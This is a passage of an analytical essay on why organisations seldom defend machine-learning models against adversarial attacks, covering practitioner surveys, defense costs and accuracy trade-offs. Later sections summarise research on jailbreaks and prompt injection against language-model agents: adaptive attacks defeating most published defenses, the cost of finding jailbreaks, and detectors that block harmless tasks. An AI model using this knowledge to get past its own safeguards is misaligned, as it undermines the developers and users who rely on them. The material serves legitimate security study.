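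A defender of the explanation can reply that having heard of an attack is not enough. The three participants who had studied the topic at university could not describe a defense, and the contractor's employee misunderstood what an attacker needed. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) likewise notes that practitioners who know the risks struggle to evaluate the security of their own models. It also describes awareness as generally low, but bases this on earlier studies, including the one by Boenisch and colleagues, rather than on new measurements.

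This reply has some force. The explanation would then be about practical skill, such as being able to attack one's own model, choose a suitable defense and check that it works. The figures from Kumar and colleagues would fit this version if the three organizations that said they secured their systems were among the five with working knowledge, because none of the others would then have said so. The paper does not show whether they were. Even if they were, the knowledge may have led them to secure their systems, or the need to secure their systems may have led them to acquire the knowledge.

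### Does ignorance come first?

Surveys can find that knowledge of attacks and use of defenses are both rare without showing which causes the other. Practitioners may have no defenses because they don't know about the attacks, or they may never have learned about the attacks because nothing in their work required it. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of AI developers in Europe, similarly notes that the survey format leaves little room to find out why people feel unequipped to handle privacy risks.

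Several respondents gave the second reason themselves. One told Boenisch and colleagues that they had not needed to build up the knowledge because they had not yet worked with sensitive data. The respondent quoted in the paper's title, "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems", went on to explain that the systems were mainly for research, not production. This person may have been right not to spend time on defenses.

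Other software developers also seem to learn about protection when a new task requires it. Boenisch and colleagues cite a survey of about 200 app developers by Rebecca Balebako and colleagues, in which most had no formal training in privacy and learned about it this way. The data scientist in military intelligence fits this pattern, since that team saw adversarial attacks "all the time".

But practitioners who need protection do not reliably learn about security. Respondents who worked with data directly about individuals had an average awareness score of 0.35, compared with 0.32 for those whose data had nothing to do with people, and the difference was not significant. The contractor with the exposed interface had reason to learn how evasion works but still misunderstood it. If an attack leaves no obvious trace, a team may not discover that it needs this knowledge.

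Clients' and practitioners' ignorance of adversarial attacks can reinforce each other. Clients who have never heard of the attacks do not ask for protection, so practitioners have no reason to study the subject and do not tell their next clients about it. Ignorance seems to be a barrier especially for people who would act if they understood the risk, but it is probably not the main barrier for those who already know about the attacks and still do nothing.

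Practitioners may also leave out defenses because nobody asks for them. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues gave computer science students programming tasks that involved storing passwords. The students used significantly more security measures only when the researchers explicitly asked for them, and knowing about good practice did not guarantee a secure program. At most of the companies where Mink and colleagues' participants worked, nobody had asked for defenses. Practitioners who were asked to defend a model would still have more to learn than the students, because protecting passwords is a much better understood problem.

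## The explanation that nobody is assigned or funded to defend models

A data scientist may know how evasion attacks work and want to prevent them, but still leave a model undefended because the employer has given nobody the time, money or responsibility to defend it. If so, teaching staff about adversarial attacks would change little.

The best argument for this explanation comes from the history of ordinary software. In 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server because of an error in a single line of code. As Kumar and colleagues recount, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months in early 2002 to fix all its known security bugs, and paired security experts with developers. This effort became a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle. After Microsoft introduced it, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista,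 and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of its database software. Microsoft's programmers had probably known a good deal about security before 2002. The difference was that management now assigned them to work on it and gave them time and expert help.

Microsoft's own researchers made this comparison, and it covers different products, so other changes may explain part of the drop. A classifier's blind spots are also harder to repair than a faulty line of code. Still, the example shows how much an organization may achieve by changing its priorities and assignments.

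### Mandate and budget

All 28 organizations in the Microsoft interviews considered AI security important, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem of adversarial attacks. All six were large organizations or government bodies, which suggests that smaller ones could not afford it. This is weak evidence, though, because between 18 and 22 of the 28 were large or governmental, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Six organizations picked at random would all have been large or governmental 5% to 20% of the time.

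Security also competes with other goals. Bieringer and colleagues asked participants at European startups which goals were on their company's checklist for machine learning. Of the 14 who answered, 13 named performance, seven privacy, six security, six explainability and four fairness. Some of them worked together, so the answers cover fewer than 14 companies, and not every goal matters for every product. But if security is not on the checklist, developers have a good reason to use any spare time to improve accuracy instead.

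Many developers do not have time to build defenses. An engineer who worked on logistics told Mink and colleagues that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", with no time or energy left for defenses. A software engineer whose work involved classifying survey participants would have needed time just to read about the attacks. Clients and managers rarely asked for defenses, so building one would have taken time from work that someone had requested.

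Hiring specialists would solve the shortage of time but not of money. The data scientist in military intelligence thought an adequate defense would require "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year. This is one person's estimate, from a field with unusually capable attackers. If it is roughly right for the bank in the running example, the team would cost more per year than the bank would lose to a single poisoning attack like those simulated by Paladini and colleagues. Even in the worst case, those attacks stole less than €400,000 on average. The bank might still want the team if it had many models to protect or expected many thieves. It could also ask its existing staff to try something cheaper.

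Several of the 12 professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues recommended hiring experts, and one suggested paying attackers to try to break the system. The respondents gave money a low rating, but this is only weak evidence that cost is unimportant, because people who do not manage a budget may underestimate how much it limits them.

### Whose job it is

Mink and colleagues asked their participants who was responsible for security. The data scientist who summarized contracts said nobody was. Another said that nobody at the companies where they had worked cared about protecting machine learning. Others named the security programmer, the IT staff, the web developers or the owner of the company, often without regard to whether those people knew anything about machine learning. Only one of the 21 participants reported a dedicated team for adversarial attacks.

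Four of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants also placed the responsibility elsewhere. One called machine learning security a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the client was more likely to be the weak point. All of them worked at small companies, so the problem isn't limited to large bureaucracies.

Boenisch and colleagues found someone in charge more often. They asked respondents who took care of the security of machine learning models where they worked, and offered answers that included the respondent, a designated expert and nobody. Most respondents named someone, although some at companies of every size chose "nobody". In their comments, respondents mentioned IT departments, security teams, data science teams and whoever puts the model into use. The researchers found no significant link between company size and the answer. However, they had divided at most 83 people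 among nine sizes and five answers, or fewer than two people per combination on average, so they could have missed any link that was not very strong.

This survey is some evidence against the view that models go undefended because nobody is responsible for defending them. Most respondents had someone in charge, yet very few used specialized defenses. The view could still be right, because an IT department may "take care of" a model by managing passwords and servers while nobody is responsible for the classifier's weaknesses. This is plausible but untested, since the questionnaire did not cover what the responsible person did.

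### Relying on the provider

Some organizations expected an outside company to have defended their models. Of the 28 organizations in the Microsoft interviews, 16 built their models with standard software libraries and ten used machine learning as a service, in which a company such as Amazon or Google supplies the models or the means to train them. Only two built their systems from scratch. One respondent who used such a service expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". A respondent to Boenisch and colleagues' survey relied heavily on Google and Amazon for training and storage, and hoped that "their default security support is enough".

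Relying on a provider makes sense for server security, since Google can protect servers better than most of its customers can, but it makes less sense for attacks that arrive as ordinary data. One of Bieringer and colleagues' participants, who worked in retail, thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, but the attacker could have uploaded the poisoned data as a user. Similarly, a cloud provider that hosts the bank's classifier cannot know that a €40 transfer is a theft.

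A customer may also be unable to fix the model. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that uses a vision model to process returned goods and loses money when fraudsters exploit the model's weaknesses. The retailer controls how it uses the model but cannot retrain it. The developer could do adversarial training but may know nothing about returns fraud. Unless a contract divides the work between them, each can reasonably think the other is responsible for defending the model.

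Providers could also make the work easier. When Mink and colleagues asked participants how they would defend a model, one said they would look for a Python package and another said they would start with the functions in Google Cloud. None of the participants knew of an existing tool.

### A poisoning attack divided among four teams

Even when every team does its own job well, an attack can pass between them. Mink and colleagues point out that poisoning enters when an organization collects data, while the damage appears only once the model is in use. The bank's fraud classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose that four teams share the work, and that a thief has taken over several customers' accounts and starts with small transfers:

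1. The security team watches logins and servers. The thief logs in with the customers' real passwords and never touches the database that holds the training data, so there is no break-in to report.
2. The operations team runs the classifier and sends the most suspicious transfers to investigators. The small thefts receive low scores, and nobody looks at them.
3. At the end of the month, the data engineers collect recent transactions for retraining. They check that the records are complete and come from the bank's own systems. The records pass, and the thefts enter the training set labeled as legitimate.
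4. The modelers retrain the classifier and test it on transactions they have held back. A few dozen wrong labels among hundreds of thousands hardly affect the accuracy. If some of the thefts are in the test set, they have the same wrong label, so the new model gets credit for letting them through.

Operations then installs the new model, and the thief raises the amounts.

To recognize the attack, someone would have to connect a customer's complaint with the label the bank had given the earlier transfers, and notice that the retrained model scores similar transfers lower than the old one did. Different people handle the complaint, the labels and the two models. The bank could reduce the risk by keeping recent transfers out of the training set until customers have had time to dispute them. But the data engineers would have to know that a few wrong labels matter, and the modelers would have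 to accept training on older data.

In Paladini and colleagues' simulations, which did not model the bank's staff, the detectors eventually caught most attacks. But at a bank organized like this one, an investigator who finds a large theft might refund the customer and close the case without asking what the model had learned from the smaller thefts.

Mink and colleagues' participants described much of this separation. An engineer who classified oil and gas reserves was usually not involved in gathering the data. A data scientist who summarized contracts did not know whether the data engineers protected the data. An engineer who supplied data knew little about the models it was meant for. Several participants assumed their data was safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had protected it.

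A data scientist and manager in banking counted on the security team as the "first line of defense" against adversarial attacks, but described it as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Clients could query the models, so an attacker could have used client access, which the security team had no reason to block.

Some security teams inspected machine learning systems, but they tested only the surrounding infrastructure. Kumar and colleagues describe machine learning environments as "illegible" to security analysts, who cannot see what happens inside them.

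Separation of roles matters less in very small companies. Four of Bieringer and colleagues' participants worked at firms with fewer than ten employees, where the same person may collect the data, train the model and deploy it. If such a firm has no defenses, the more likely reason is a lack of time, knowledge or concern.

### Is the organization really the cause?

Some of Mink and colleagues' participants took protective steps that their employers had not assigned. The software engineer who classified survey participants removed private information from the data "just because I thought it should be" removed. Two others said they personally cared or mentioned a code of honor, while several preferred to follow the company's rules.

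These cases support the organizational explanation more than they weaken it. Deleting private information is a useful mitigation because a model cannot leak data it never received, but it is also quick and familiar. Adversarial training takes longer and may lower the accuracy a manager uses to judge the project. Personal initiative seems to have been enough to get private information deleted, but only one of the 21 participants had implemented an adversarial defense.

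In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, large organizations did not have significantly more mitigations than small ones. This suggests that money is not the main obstacle, but it doesn't rule out a role for budgets, because large companies may also have more separate teams and so lose some of the benefit of their extra money. Some of the mitigations in the survey, such as documentation, also cost far less than a specialist team.

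Another problem is that ordinary software has the same organizational troubles. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study in the German software industry, found that costs led companies to reduce or postpone security work, and that separate departments failed to share what they knew. Boenisch and colleagues cite a case study by Flechais and colleagues in which many projects had nobody explicitly responsible for security. In a survey of app developers that Mink and colleagues cite, fewer than a quarter had access to a security expert, although security updates were more frequent when experts were involved.

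Yet most companies have firewalls and malware protection, so tight budgets and divided departments can't be the whole reason adversarial defenses are so much rarer. One possibility is that a company has an IT department to install a firewall but may have no equivalent for a classifier. The other is that adversarial defenses are a worse purchase, because they work less well or because the attacks are less likely.

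A missing budget may not be a cause at all. Managers who think an attack is unlikely will not pay for a defense, and the position stays empty because of that judgment. Still, 28 organizations called AI security important and only six were ready to staff it, which suggests that concern alone does not produce a budget. But the 28 were talking about AI security in general, and may have been much less worried about adversarial attacks. The need for defenses seems to have mattered more than a mandate to the team in military intelligence, which worked on them even when clients did not ask.

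A better test would follow companies that put someone in charge of defending their models and compare them with similar companies that have not yet done so. If the first group adopted defenses while the attacks and available tools stayed the same for both, then having nobody in charge would have been an obstacle. None of the studies discussed here ran such a test.

### Who was responsible in 2025 and 2026

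More companies now have someone in charge of AI, but the recent surveys do not show whether that person defends models against adversarial attacks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, found that the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. Responsible AI includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. The main obstacles to putting responsible AI into practice were still gaps in knowledge, at 59%, and budget constraints, at 48%.

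A chart in MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on the AI Index, gives the business function with primary responsibility:

| Function | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Information security | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 19% |
| AI-specific governance roles | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 13% |
| Engineering | 8% |
| Legal | 6% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 5% |
| No function | 5% |
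| Customer care or other | 2% |

Only 5% of these organizations had no function responsible for AI. But the two functions most likely to build models, data/analytics and engineering, accounted for just 21% combined. In most of these organizations, the people responsible for AI are therefore probably outside the team that would have to carry out adversarial training. Mink and colleagues described a similar separation, though here one side has been given responsibility for AI.

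Individual employees seem less certain who is responsible. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports the professional association's poll of more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit, governance and cybersecurity. Asked who was ultimately responsible for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while a fifth did not know. Fifty-six percent did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident. Data scientists might know even less, since the respondents' work involves overseeing technology. However, being accountable for AI is different from doing the defensive work, so the poll cannot show whether anything has changed since Boenisch and colleagues' survey.

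Some professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reported that departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should handle it. Some participants were certain that the provider of an AI system was accountable for it, while others found the responsibility blurred because so many parties had contributed. The interviews concerned compliance and trustworthiness rather than attacks, but the answers resemble those that Mink and colleagues heard about security.

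There are also few public signs that company leaders are pushing for defenses. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgment of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. The five risks that companies acknowledged most included cyberattacks carried out using AI, but not security vulnerabilities in AI systems themselves. This silence is only weak evidence that boards have not asked for defenses, because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it in public and may prefer not to reveal a weakness.

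## The explanation that defenses cost too much and fail too often

Several of Mink and colleagues' participants expected adversarial defenses to make their models less accurate. A data analyst who made economic forecasts for a government thought a bank would not accept this, because errors cost it money: "The accuracy is very important for them." The analyst thought the security staff would have to adapt, rather than the people who build the models. The logistics engineer who had no time for defenses thought customers would accept lower accuracy only if the threat could make the whole project collapse.

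If this explanation is right, a company could have knowledgeable staff, a budget and someone in charge, and still sensibly decide against a defense. The best case for it is that defenses impose several burdens at once, and many stop working when an attacker makes a serious effort.

### The price of training

Adversarial training is the defense that researchers have studied most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

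min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the model's error. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to the input, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches S for the change that raises the error most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep that worst error small. Ordinary training minimizes the average error without the inner search.

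Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate the solution in small steps. At each step, they use the gradient to move the input toward a larger error, then bring it back if it has left S. This takes a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The gradient changes as the input moves, so each step needs its own pair of passes. A ten-step search therefore takes ten pairs, and updating the weights takes one more. Ordinary training needs only one pair per update, so a one-day training run would take about eleven days.

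*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) puts the extra cost far higher, at 100 to over 1,000 times, citing Mądry and colleagues. The number of passes alone doesn't support this. Larger networks may explain part of the difference, since Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Its decision boundary has to avoid every permitted alteration of each example as well as the example itself. If the robust network were ten times as large, the extra cost would be roughly 110 times.

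Developers who want the best results also use more data. The top model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, trained with 300 million synthetic images, while the original training set has 50,000 photographs.

How much this matters depends on the size of the model. Raff and colleagues give a range of $40 to $100,000 for training a conventional model, which would become $440 to $1.1 million at eleven times the cost, and a company that retrains every quarter would pay that four times a year. But many models in business are small. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, trained neural networks to detect network intrusions. The slowest run in their main comparison took 37 seconds, and would still take less than seven minutes if it were eleven times as long.

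A bank with a fraud classifier of that size would probably find it harder to define S. Researchers working with photographs usually let every pixel change slightly, but for transfers the bank has to work out which features a thief can alter, by how much, and in which combinations. The training offers no assurance against changes the bank leaves out.

### Why robust models lose accuracy

Models learn many weak correlations that help them predict but that an attacker can exploit. According to Raff and colleagues, robust models are less accurate because they don't use these correlations. In a simplified example, the loss of accuracy can be large.

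Suppose a bank's fraud classifier has one strong signal that is right for 90% of transfers, and a thief can't change it. The classifier also has 100 weak signals. Each averages +0.2 for frauds and −0.2 for legitimate transfers, with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is right only about 58% of the time. If the weak signals vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a classifier that uses this average is right about 98% of the time.

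Now suppose that a thief can lower each weak signal by 0.4. The average for frauds falls from +0.2 to −0.2, the same as for legitimate transfers, and the classifier misses about 98% of them. A model that has to withstand this thief can't use the weak signals. It relies on the strong one and is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. The bank is much better protected, but it loses about eight percentage points of accuracy when nobody attacks.

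The loss depends on what the attacker can change. If a thief can't alter a customer's payment history, the bank can use every weak signal in it.

The most complete measurements come from image classification. RobustBench's main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. In April 2026 it included these models:

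| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Same network as the undefended model, with 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Top-ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top model's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the undefended model's, but that means about a fifth more errors, as the error rate rises from 5.2% to 6.3%. At these rates, a bank handling a million transfers a day would misjudge 11,000 more of them daily. It would also remain vulnerable to attack, because the top model gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack.

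The undefended model in this ranking is also rather weak. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended models, the best of which reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10. How much accuracy a defense appears to lose therefore depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The robust model with 92.44% clean accuracy is 2.3 points below RobustBench's undefended model, 3.6 below the 96% that other researchers reported for the same kind of network, and 7.1 below the best undefended model. For a practitioner, the fairest comparison is probably with the best undefended model they could afford to run.

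Defenses reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. When Bunzel compared only models with identical architectures, the average loss was about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. These averages probably overstate the loss from current methods, because they include models from as early as 2018. But progress has been slow on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench's top model has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy.

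Developers can avoid some of the loss by combining a robust network with an ordinary one, but they then have to run a second network on every input. One such pair on RobustBench has 95.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the undefended model, and 68.1% robust accuracy. Fraud detection has no comparable ranking, but the extra false alarms in Paladini and colleagues' simulations show that banks can face the same trade-off.

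### Slower answers and private training

Randomized smoothing adds computation every time someone uses the model. Suppose the bank's classifier takes 2 milliseconds to score a transfer. Scoring 100 noisy copies one after another takes 0.2 seconds, and scoring 1,000 takes 2 seconds, which is a long wait for a customer at a checkout. The bank could score the copies in parallel, but it would need hardware for 1,000 times the work.

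Using fewer copies weakens the guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, the guarantee covers changes up to a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The bank can only estimate p from its copies. If all 100 copies agree, it can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a distance of 1.5σ. If all 1,000 agree, the same confidence gives a p of at least 0.993 and a distance of about 2.5σ. So the bank must classify ten times as many copies to extend the distance by roughly two-thirds. Adding more noise would also extend it, but noisier copies are harder to classify correctly.

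Some defenses for AI agents are slow because they call a language model again to check the agent's work. In tests of *AgentSentry* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, the average time for a harmless task rose from 17 to 38 seconds, and the amount of text the models processed rose two and a half times. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared nine defenses, and with the slowest, the agent took about three times as long as with no defense. Defenses that only rephrase or mark up the prompt added almost no time but gave limited protection. Some defenses that restrict the agent's actions made it faster, but an agent may stop early because it can't complete the task.

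Differential privacy reduces accuracy because it limits what a model can learn from a few records. Suppose five customers fall victim to a new kind of fraud and the bank trains with ε = 0.1. Since one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, all five can change it by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the model had a 10% chance of learning to catch this fraud without those records, it has at most a 16.5% chance with them. The limit affects patterns that appear in thousands of records much less. A larger ε loosens the limit but weakens privacy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off can be too severe, but also point to many successful uses in practice.

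### How published defenses failed

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated published defenses, so a company that accepts these costs may still not get lasting protection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts the best-known cases. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them. A year later Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless for guiding an attack but left the adversarial examples in place. Standard attacks failed, so the models looked robust until someone designed an attack for each defense.

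Researchers responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but this was not enough. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) points out that the inventors of those defenses had already used adaptive tests. An inventor may not think of the attack that works, or may not try as hard as a rival would to break the defense.

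Standard tests have since made failures easier to spot. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that almost all models were less robust under a common set of attacks than their original publications had reported. Five of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard now have a best-known robust accuracy below 10%, and one has 0%. Some of the five appeared at leading conferences, and a practitioner who had installed any of them in 2020 would have gained almost no protection.

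Mądry and colleagues' method has held up much better. They reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and after years of stronger attacks it still scores 44% on the leaderboard. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues conclude more generally in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails against new ones, and that only adversarial training that searches for the worst change during training has produced meaningful robustness. This is the kind of training that needs eleven pairs of passes.

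Certified defenses avoid this problem within their stated limits, but they can reduce accuracy even more. RobustBench includes a certified model from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32% and a clean accuracy of only 45%.

### Defenses for language models

The same thing happened with language models. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses. These used special instructions, additional training or separate detectors to stop either prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

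*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar result by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight prompt-injection defenses and got past each one more than half the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who made only a few attempts and learned only whether each one succeeded. Both studies tested PIGuard, a detector that screens text for hidden instructions. PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed test. Nasr and colleagues' attack succeeded against it 71% of the time, while Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 28% of the time with one underlying model and 4.6% with another. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and tests, but they suggest that PIGuard stops many attacks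 by people with limited means.

PIGuard also stops a lot of legitimate work. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and another detector reduced the share of harmless tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a detector's false alarms cut the success rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 69% to 41.5%. Few companies would accept that loss even if the detector caught every attack.

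Combining defenses has not solved the problem either. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defense that strengthened every request and checked every answer. On two models, this combination had the lowest attack success of the defenses compared. But it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, and attackers allowed ten tries still succeeded for up to 45% of the harmful behaviors tested.

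Some defenses did better by limiting what an agent can do, so they don't have to recognize malicious text. For example, a payment assistant might be allowed to send money only to recipients the user has named. In Ma and colleagues' main tests, attacks on three such systems, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of task. DRIFT interfered with harmless tasks, cutting their completion from 70% to 46% with one model. Progent and ROPE reduced completion by at most seven points. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. A fourth system, CaMeL, was the most effective against attacks overall but reduced the completion of harmless tasks the most on four of the five models.

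Filters can also work when their target is clearly defined. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter on the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every defense that relied on the model itself eventually failed. Checking whether an answer contains protected information is easier than judging whether a request is malicious. The result refutes the claim that all defenses fail, though a new kind of attack might still succeed.

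### Cheaper defenses and costlier attacks

Defenders of these techniques can argue that the eleven-fold increase in training computation is out of date. A single backward pass can provide gradients for both the input and the weights, so developers can use it to improve the attack and train the model at the same time. They can also replace the ten-step search with one step from a random starting point, which takes two pairs of passes in total. RobustBench lists several fast methods like these. One has 87.2% clean and 44.8% robust accuracy, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' method on the same type of network. Three others have robust accuracies between 41% and 44%.

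The fast methods are a good answer to the complaint about training time, but they offer less protection. They match the results of 2018, while the best current model is almost 30 points more robust. A company therefore has to choose between fast training and the best available robustness.

A simpler model may avoid the choice in some applications. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of their intrusion detectors and found that networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were generally harder to fool. One simple model beat deeper ones that had undergone adversarial training, and it trained faster. But removing too many features weakened detection. Cutting them from 30 to 12 lowered the simplest network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.995 to 0.960. The researchers tested only attacks that follow the gradient. Obfuscated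 gradients have made other defenses look stronger against such attacks than they were, which is a reason to wait for tests with other attacks.

Another reply is that robustness could be useful even without attackers, because a model that resists deliberate changes might also work better with blurred photographs, faulty sensors or new spending habits. This would make the lost accuracy easier to justify, but the evidence is weak. Raff and colleagues say that robust models are not commonly more accurate on the full range of natural data. RobustBench ranks resistance to ordinary image corruptions separately from resistance to attacks, so a buyer can't assume that one comes with the other.

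The most convincing reply is that a defense doesn't have to be unbreakable. It is useful if breaking it takes more time or money than an attacker is willing to spend, and some defenses for language models have made attacks much more expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably across many harmful requests. The estimate was $58 for the weakest of the four leading models it tested. For the two strongest, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

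In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it found jailbreaks of this kind in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. This is compatible with Nasr and colleagues' results, since a defense that a patient expert can always break can still be too much trouble for most people to break.

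Making attacks more expensive would deter some attackers more than others. A card thief risks a stolen card on each attempt, so a detector that forces ten times as many attempts could make the theft unprofitable. The added expense matters less when an attacker can reuse a successful method or sell it to others. According to FAR.AI, the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, which an ordinary company with one fraud classifier can't match. Whether partial protection is worth its price also depends on how often attacks occur.

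### Whether these costs put practitioners off

The measured drawbacks of defenses explain few of the decisions that practitioners described in interviews. Almost none of Mink and colleagues' participants had tried a defense, and someone who has never trained a robust model can't know how much accuracy it would lose on their data. The analyst was predicting what a bank would want, and the engineer what customers would accept. Neither described a client who had considered a defense and rejected it.

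The drawbacks of defenses may still help explain why practitioners who never considered those drawbacks have no protection. Several participants hoped to find ready-made defenses in the software libraries they already used. But adversarial training multiplies training time, usually lowers accuracy, and needs someone to decide which changes an attacker can make. Without these drawbacks, the makers of those libraries could turn it on by default, which would give some protection even to practitioners who knew nothing about evasion. This is a plausible guess that none of the interview studies tested.

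Mink and colleagues suggest that practitioners may also hesitate because they don't know whether today's defenses will keep working. This uncertainty would mainly affect people who follow the research, and it may be a good reason for them to wait. A defense's drawbacks, such as lost accuracy, are also more likely to deter practitioners who already know about it. Many respondents to Boenisch and colleagues' survey, for example, had heard of TensorFlow Privacy but never used it. Their answers don't show whether they had weighed the loss of accuracy or had never needed the library. Interviews with companies that tried a defense and then removed it would provide better evidence.

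## The explanation that the attacks seem irrelevant in practice

Even a reliable defense is of no use if nobody attacks the model, and many practitioners think an attack is unlikely. In a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, about half rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems within 12 months as low or very low, and only 17% rated it as high or very high. In Bieringer and colleagues' study of European startups, seven of 15 participants questioned attackers' motives or abilities. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that phishing and malware were far more pressing.

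If practitioners are right that the attacks are irrelevant in practice, then even those who understand evasion, have a budget and know of a defense that works could reasonably spend the money on threats they face every week instead. This would also explain why companies that buy firewalls and malware protection do not buy adversarial defenses.

### Why practitioners dismissed the attacks

Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked respondents how relevant it was and why. They then sorted the explanations. The table shows how many replies gave each reason for dismissing an attack. A reply could give several reasons, and a dash means the researchers did not report that reason for that attack.

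| Ground for dismissing the attack | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have no access | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| It does not apply to this use | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Doubts about the attacker, such as a lack of motive | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Some defense is already in place | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| It is too hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
| The data is not sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
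| All replies dismissing the attack | 51 | 49 | 45 | 40 |

Many of these reasons are specific to one product. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies that the organization ran itself, so outsiders had little chance to tamper with it. Another respondent's company updated its model continuously, so a stolen copy would become outdated.

Respondents at IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as significantly more relevant than other respondents did, as expected if people were judging their own situation. However, the 18 respondents in healthcare did not rate membership inference as more relevant than others did, even though this attack can reveal that someone is a patient. With so few people, the survey could have missed a difference.

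Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI before describing any attack. They counted 35 mentions of ordinary security problems, such as access control, and 21 of adversarial attacks. One respondent wrote that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent".

But irrelevance cannot be the whole explanation. In the survey replies, people argued more often that poisoning was relevant than that it was not (69 replies to 51), and the same was true of evasion (54 to 49). If the people who considered these attacks relevant had no defense, they must have had some other reason. In six replies, however, people called evasion relevant but described it as an ordinary malfunction, so they may not have been thinking of attackers.

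### Cheap tricks against real systems

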